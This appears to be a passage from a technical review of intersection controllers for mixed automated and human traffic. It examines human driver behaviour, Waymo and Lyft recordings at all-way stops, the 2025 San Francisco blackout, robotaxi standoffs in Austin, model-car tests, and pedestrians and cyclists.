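None of these routing studies tests a network that keeps some signals and sends controlled vehicles to the intersections without them. Islam and Li leave such networks to future work. A network like this might need a smaller share of controlled vehicles citywide than one with no signals, because the intersections with signals could work without controlled vehicles.

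## How real drivers respond, and what has been seen on roads

Most of the simulated human drivers in these studies follow a formula that stays the same whether 10% or 90% of the traffic is controlled. *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, a policy brief, warns that car-following models often reproduce human driving poorly, which could cause trouble at intersections. The brief is about automated vehicles that drive by such models, but researchers use similar formulas to simulate people.

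### What simulated drivers leave out

Some drivers creep a metre or two past the line while they wait. On a 25-metre path, a car that has crept 2 metres forward occupies the first segment of Wang and colleagues' occupancy map, just as a crossing car would, so their fixed rule makes the controlled vehicle wait. If the driver who crept forward is waiting to see what the controlled vehicle does, neither moves. The rule could ignore slow vehicles in the first segment, but the controlled vehicle would then react late when one of them accelerated.

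Drivers also wave each other through. When a driver waves at a controlled vehicle that can't interpret the gesture, the vehicle stays where it is, and a scheduler that predicts the driver will cross keeps that time reserved for the driver. After a few seconds the driver may give up and go, perhaps just as the controller predicts that the driver will stay stopped and sends the controlled vehicle in.

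Impatience matters most for controllers that block queues, because they keep people waiting in front of an intersection that may look empty. In Islam and Li's simulations at 40% penetration, the average wait on one approach stayed above a minute for about four minutes, and the simulated drivers put up with it. Suppose each of five drivers behind a stopped car has a 2% chance per minute of pulling out around it, through the oncoming lane if necessary. The chance that at least one does so within four minutes is

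$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

That driver would reach the intersection on the wrong side of the road, where the controller does not account for approaching vehicles. Other people wait longer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman sat behind two driverless Waymo taxis at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police.

Other drivers can also easily misread why a controlled vehicle has stopped. Drivers behind it may think it has broken down and try to pass. Drivers on other approaches may think it is giving way and enter the intersection, and a second later the controller may tell it to go.

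Crossing in groups can also confuse human drivers, who expect vehicles at an all-way stop to take turns one at a time. A controlled vehicle breaks that pattern when it gives up its turn, and again when it later crosses with three followers. A human driver at the front of another approach may enter after the first car of the group, believing it is now their turn. To prevent this, the controller would have to release a group only when controlled vehicles are at the front of the crossing lanes.

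A driver who knows that an automated vehicle will brake can go first even when it is the automated vehicle's turn. The automated vehicle then waits longer, and so does everyone behind it.

### Do people take advantage of automated cars?

Soni and colleagues tested 18 drivers on a closed course in the Netherlands, using a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which a person drives while it appears to drive itself. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car than in front of an ordinary one. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, the experiment suggested that people could exploit automated vehicles by merging abruptly in front of them.

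The effect probably varies between drivers. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups and showed them encounters with automated and human-driven vehicles in a supervised online experiment. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around automated vehicles and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them. These results come from questionnaires, and people may not drive the way they say they would.

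People may also drive differently as automated vehicles become common. In driving simulators, they follow the vehicle ahead more closely when more of the surrounding traffic is automated. A traffic simulation that uses the same human driver model at 20% and 80% penetration omits this effect.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash records to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The lower rate of rear-end crashes gives some reason to think that Waymo's driving does not regularly confuse the people behind.

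But those cars stop for reasons other drivers can often see, such as a red light or a pedestrian. A car that stops at an open intersection to hold back a queue might not have as good a record.

### Waymo and Lyft cars at all-way stops

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues analysed recordings from automated cars at intersections where every approach has a stop sign. The recordings come from about 570 hours of Waymo driving in six US cities and more than 1,000 hours of Lyft driving in Palo Alto, California. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and records the positions of the automated car and the vehicles around it ten times a second.

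The researchers selected pairs of vehicles that passed the same point less than 10 seconds apart, in which at least one vehicle had changed speed by more than 3 metres per second. They found 1,185 pairs on crossing paths and 1,424 on merging paths. In 1,639 of the pairs, both drivers were human.

The table shows two of their measures, averaged over each group. The gap is the post-encroachment time. Required braking is the highest value during the approach of

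$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $v$ is the second vehicle's speed and $d$ its distance from the shared point. This is the braking that would stop it exactly there, and the driver may not actually have braked that hard.

| Measure | First vehicle, then second | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (s) | Human, then human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
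| Gap (s) | Automated, then human | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Gap (s) | Human, then automated | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |
| Required braking (m/s²) | Human, then human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Required braking (m/s²) | Automated, then human | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Required braking (m/s²) | Human, then automated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Automated cars that went second left larger gaps than human drivers did, by about 1 second for Waymo and 2.5 seconds for Lyft. Human drivers who went second behind an automated car left smaller gaps than they did behind another human, although for Waymo cars on crossing paths the difference could be due to chance. These human drivers also needed to brake 30% to 53% harder.

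Rahmani and colleagues describe a paradox in which automated cars keep larger safety margins, but their caution may create unsafe situations because human drivers don't expect it. The researchers suggest that people brake late because they can't tell whether the automated car is yielding or going.

The measurements support the first half of this claim better than the second. A required deceleration of 0.9 m/s² is gentle, about half the comfortable deceleration in the Intelligent Driver Model. The averages may hide some hard braking, but the recordings include no crashes. The recordings also don't show what the drivers were thinking, and drivers who trusted the automated car to get out of the way would also keep rolling and leave a smaller gap.

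The evidence that automated cars make human driving more uniform is also mixed. Human drivers left much more consistent gaps behind an automated Lyft car on a crossing path than behind another human driver (standard deviations of 1.28 and 2.18 seconds), but the braking they needed varied slightly more.

To look for drivers who take another vehicle's turn, the researchers used a measure called time advantage:

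$$\text{TA} = \frac{d_2}{v_2} - \frac{d_1}{v_1}$$

Vehicle 1 is the one that went first. Suppose a human driver is 20 metres from the shared point and an automated car is 15 metres from it, both moving at 5 metres per second. The automated car would arrive one second earlier. If the human driver speeds up and goes first anyway, the human's car is vehicle 1, and its time advantage before speeding up was −1 second. Human drivers who went ahead of Lyft cars often had negative values, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people exploited Lyft's caution more than Waymo's.

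Statistical tests found a clear difference between the two passing orders (human first or automated car first) for Lyft but none for Waymo. This contrast is not firm, because the published test values for Waymo imply only about 45 measurements per group for crossing paths and 34 for merging paths. With so few, even differences as large as Lyft's would not have been statistically significant. The Waymo cars may therefore have met the same behaviour without the tests detecting it.

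Caution could reduce the capacity a controller can achieve. In the earlier example, the minor road had a capacity of about 366 vehicles an hour. By a rough calculation, this would fall to about 290 if every vehicle on the minor road needed an extra 1.25 seconds, the difference between Waymo cars and human drivers on crossing paths, and to about 220 with Lyft's extra 2.67 seconds. A controlled vehicle at the front of an approach that can't stop the crossing traffic would impose some of this loss on the drivers behind it.

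The recordings also suggest that simulated drivers pull away too quickly. Human drivers starting from a standstill after another human had passed accelerated at an average of 0.6 to 1.2 m/s². Yan and Wu's simulated human drivers can accelerate at up to 2.6 m/s². At that rate they cover 20 metres in 3.9 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds at a steady 1.2 m/s² and 8.2 seconds at 0.6 m/s². The true difference is smaller, because the simulated figure is a maximum and the real ones are averages. Still, a group of real drivers may take longer to clear the intersection than a controller tuned to simulated drivers allows for.

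### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service and, according to Fortune, resumed it the next evening.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

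Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a support centre can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits are short if 10 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted.

Waymo says the main causes of the gridlock were the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic at some intersections. But the account comes from the company whose cars were stuck, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called for Waymo to be much more forthcoming. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune, called the scale of the disruption concerning.

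Each car controlled only its own driving, and none held back a queue to let others cross. Their failure and the 7,000 successful crossings therefore don't show whether intersection controllers would work in a blackout.

In the simulated blackout, the controlled vehicles kept working normally after the lights went out. This is a weakness, because the San Francisco power cut affected the signals and the cars' decisions at the same time. A power cut could also disable roadside equipment and overload remote support across a whole district. If a controlled vehicle then stops at the entrance to wait for help, it holds up the vehicles behind it, and nobody controls for how long.

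Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross more decisively. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about Waymo cars making congestion worse on 4 July 2026. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) notes that the US road safety regulator warned the same month of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The warning wasn't specifically about the power cut, but it is relevant because a police officer directing traffic at a dark intersection is outside the controller's command and has authority over the vehicles it does command.

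### Three companies on one narrow street

In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed driverless cars from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocking each other. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cars met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Tesla reversed and moved forward several times without clearing the way. The report attributes the deadlock to the companies' separate software, which cannot negotiate who goes first.

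Herger (2026) adds in *First Robotaxi Triell* that the companies trained their cars to deal with human drivers, and that other driverless cars are unpredictable in different ways. About a week later, Alvarez (2026) described a second standoff in Austin, in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, after a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane.

These reports are weak evidence about intersections. They rely on bystanders' videos without the cars' own records, so nobody outside the companies can say why each car moved as it did. The problem is also different, because on a narrow street one car may have to reverse to let another pass, while at an intersection it is usually enough for one to wait.

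A lack of communication between fleets would still be a serious problem for the controllers in the earlier sections. Wang and colleagues' vehicles, for example, have to share their queue estimates and Go decisions. A car from a company that uses different messages, or none, is effectively a human-driven vehicle to this system. Suppose 60% of a city's vehicles are automated but are split equally among three fleets that don't cooperate. Each fleet's controller then has a penetration rate of 20%, and an average of four vehicles it can't command follow each one it can. If all three fleets used the same controller, that average would be 0.67.

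A common standard would prevent this. ETSI, a European standards body, is working on messages that vehicles can use to coordinate manoeuvres, but hasn't finished them.

### Physical tests

In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) built a small intersection and ran four model cars through it. The cars are a tenth of normal size, about half a metre long, and drive at up to 1 metre per second around an 11-by-8-metre figure-eight track. At the crossing, two always go straight, one turns right and one turns left.

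The system works much like Dresner and Stone's reservations, but with four square areas instead of a fine grid of tiles. When a car's plan doesn't fit, the controller replies with later times for the car to enter and leave each area, and the car sends a new plan. If the car and controller haven't agreed on a plan before the car leaves a 2-metre zone in front of the crossing, the system switches to a backup mode, which in the experiment stopped all four cars.

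The cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, and the run ended when a battery ran out. This shows that radio links, positioning and scheduling can work together for that long on real hardware. According to Farina and colleagues, earlier field trials typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing.

All four cars followed the controller, so the experiment doesn't test mixed traffic. A backup that stops every vehicle also works only if they all obey it. Model cars are easier to stop than real ones, too. If a model car can brake at 4.5 m/s², it stops from full speed in 11 centimetres, less than a quarter of its length. At the same braking rate, a real car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 11 metres, more than twice its length.

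A few physical tests have included human drivers. In Ahn and colleagues' laboratory test, a person drove one of the three model cars, and the supervisor couldn't override that driver. In Fang and colleagues' 2026 field test, one person drove a real car. Neither test put a line of human drivers behind a stopped controlled car to see how long they would wait, or whether they would follow it across as a group.

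Such a test looks feasible. In the 2017 experiment on stop-and-go waves, at least 20 human drivers shared a track with one automated car. With a similar group at a closed intersection, researchers could hold queues for 10, 30 and 60 seconds and record who creeps forward, pulls out or enters out of turn.

### People on foot and on bicycles

Most of the simulations leave out pedestrians and cyclists. Including them would change more than the capacity figures, because they can't receive commands and a stopped car doesn't block their way.

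A pedestrian on the northern crosswalk is in the way of everyone entering from the north and everyone leaving by the northern exit. That is four of the eight straight and left-turning streams, plus two streams of right turns. At 1.2 metres per second, crossing 14 metres of road takes about 12 seconds. If pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and each takes $s$ seconds to cross, the share of time with somebody on the crosswalk is

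$$1 - e^{-\lambda s}$$

If pedestrians cross as soon as they arrive, someone is in the crosswalk 18% of the time with 60 pedestrians an hour and 63% of the time with 300. With 300, a reservation system would have to keep the tiles near that crosswalk free of vehicles for most of the hour, or make pedestrians wait and cross together.

Learned policies would need new inputs and new rewards to account for pedestrians. Both the 97 numbers in Wang and colleagues' observation and the waiting time in the reward describe only vehicles, so the policy is not rewarded for leaving gaps for pedestrians. Even if the override rule treated an occupied crosswalk as a conflicting path, a pedestrian at the kerb might still wait a very long time. Designers could count pedestrians as a ninth stream, with its own queue and waiting time, but the controller would still need a way to signal to them when to walk.

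Holding back traffic can also endanger pedestrians, who may take a stopped car as an invitation to cross even though the policy decides again every second whether the car should go. On an approach with several lanes, a controlled car that blocks one lane can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane, which may still be open. The controlled car's emergency braking protects the pedestrian from that car but not from the other driver.

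How pedestrians would respond is uncertain. They might learn that automated cars always stop, and so walk out in front of them, which would leave a car with a cautious controller waiting on a busy street. In a survey described in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, however, pedestrians were more cautious around automated vehicles than around ordinary ones in all but one situation, though experience might change that. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which reported that pedestrians and cyclists have already had close calls with Waymo cars.

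Cyclists are harder for a blocking controller to manage. A cyclist can ride past a stopped car on a single-lane road and reach the entrance first, so the car no longer blocks everyone in the lane. At 5 metres per second, a cyclist needs 5 seconds to cross a 25-metre intersection, twice as long as a car moving at 10 metres per second. Wang and colleagues' queue estimate, which allows 5 metres for each vehicle, would also miss cyclists who wait beside the cars.

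Push-button pedestrian signals would guarantee people on foot a turn to cross. But they would bring back some of the signals these methods are meant to replace, and they would also stop working in a power cut.
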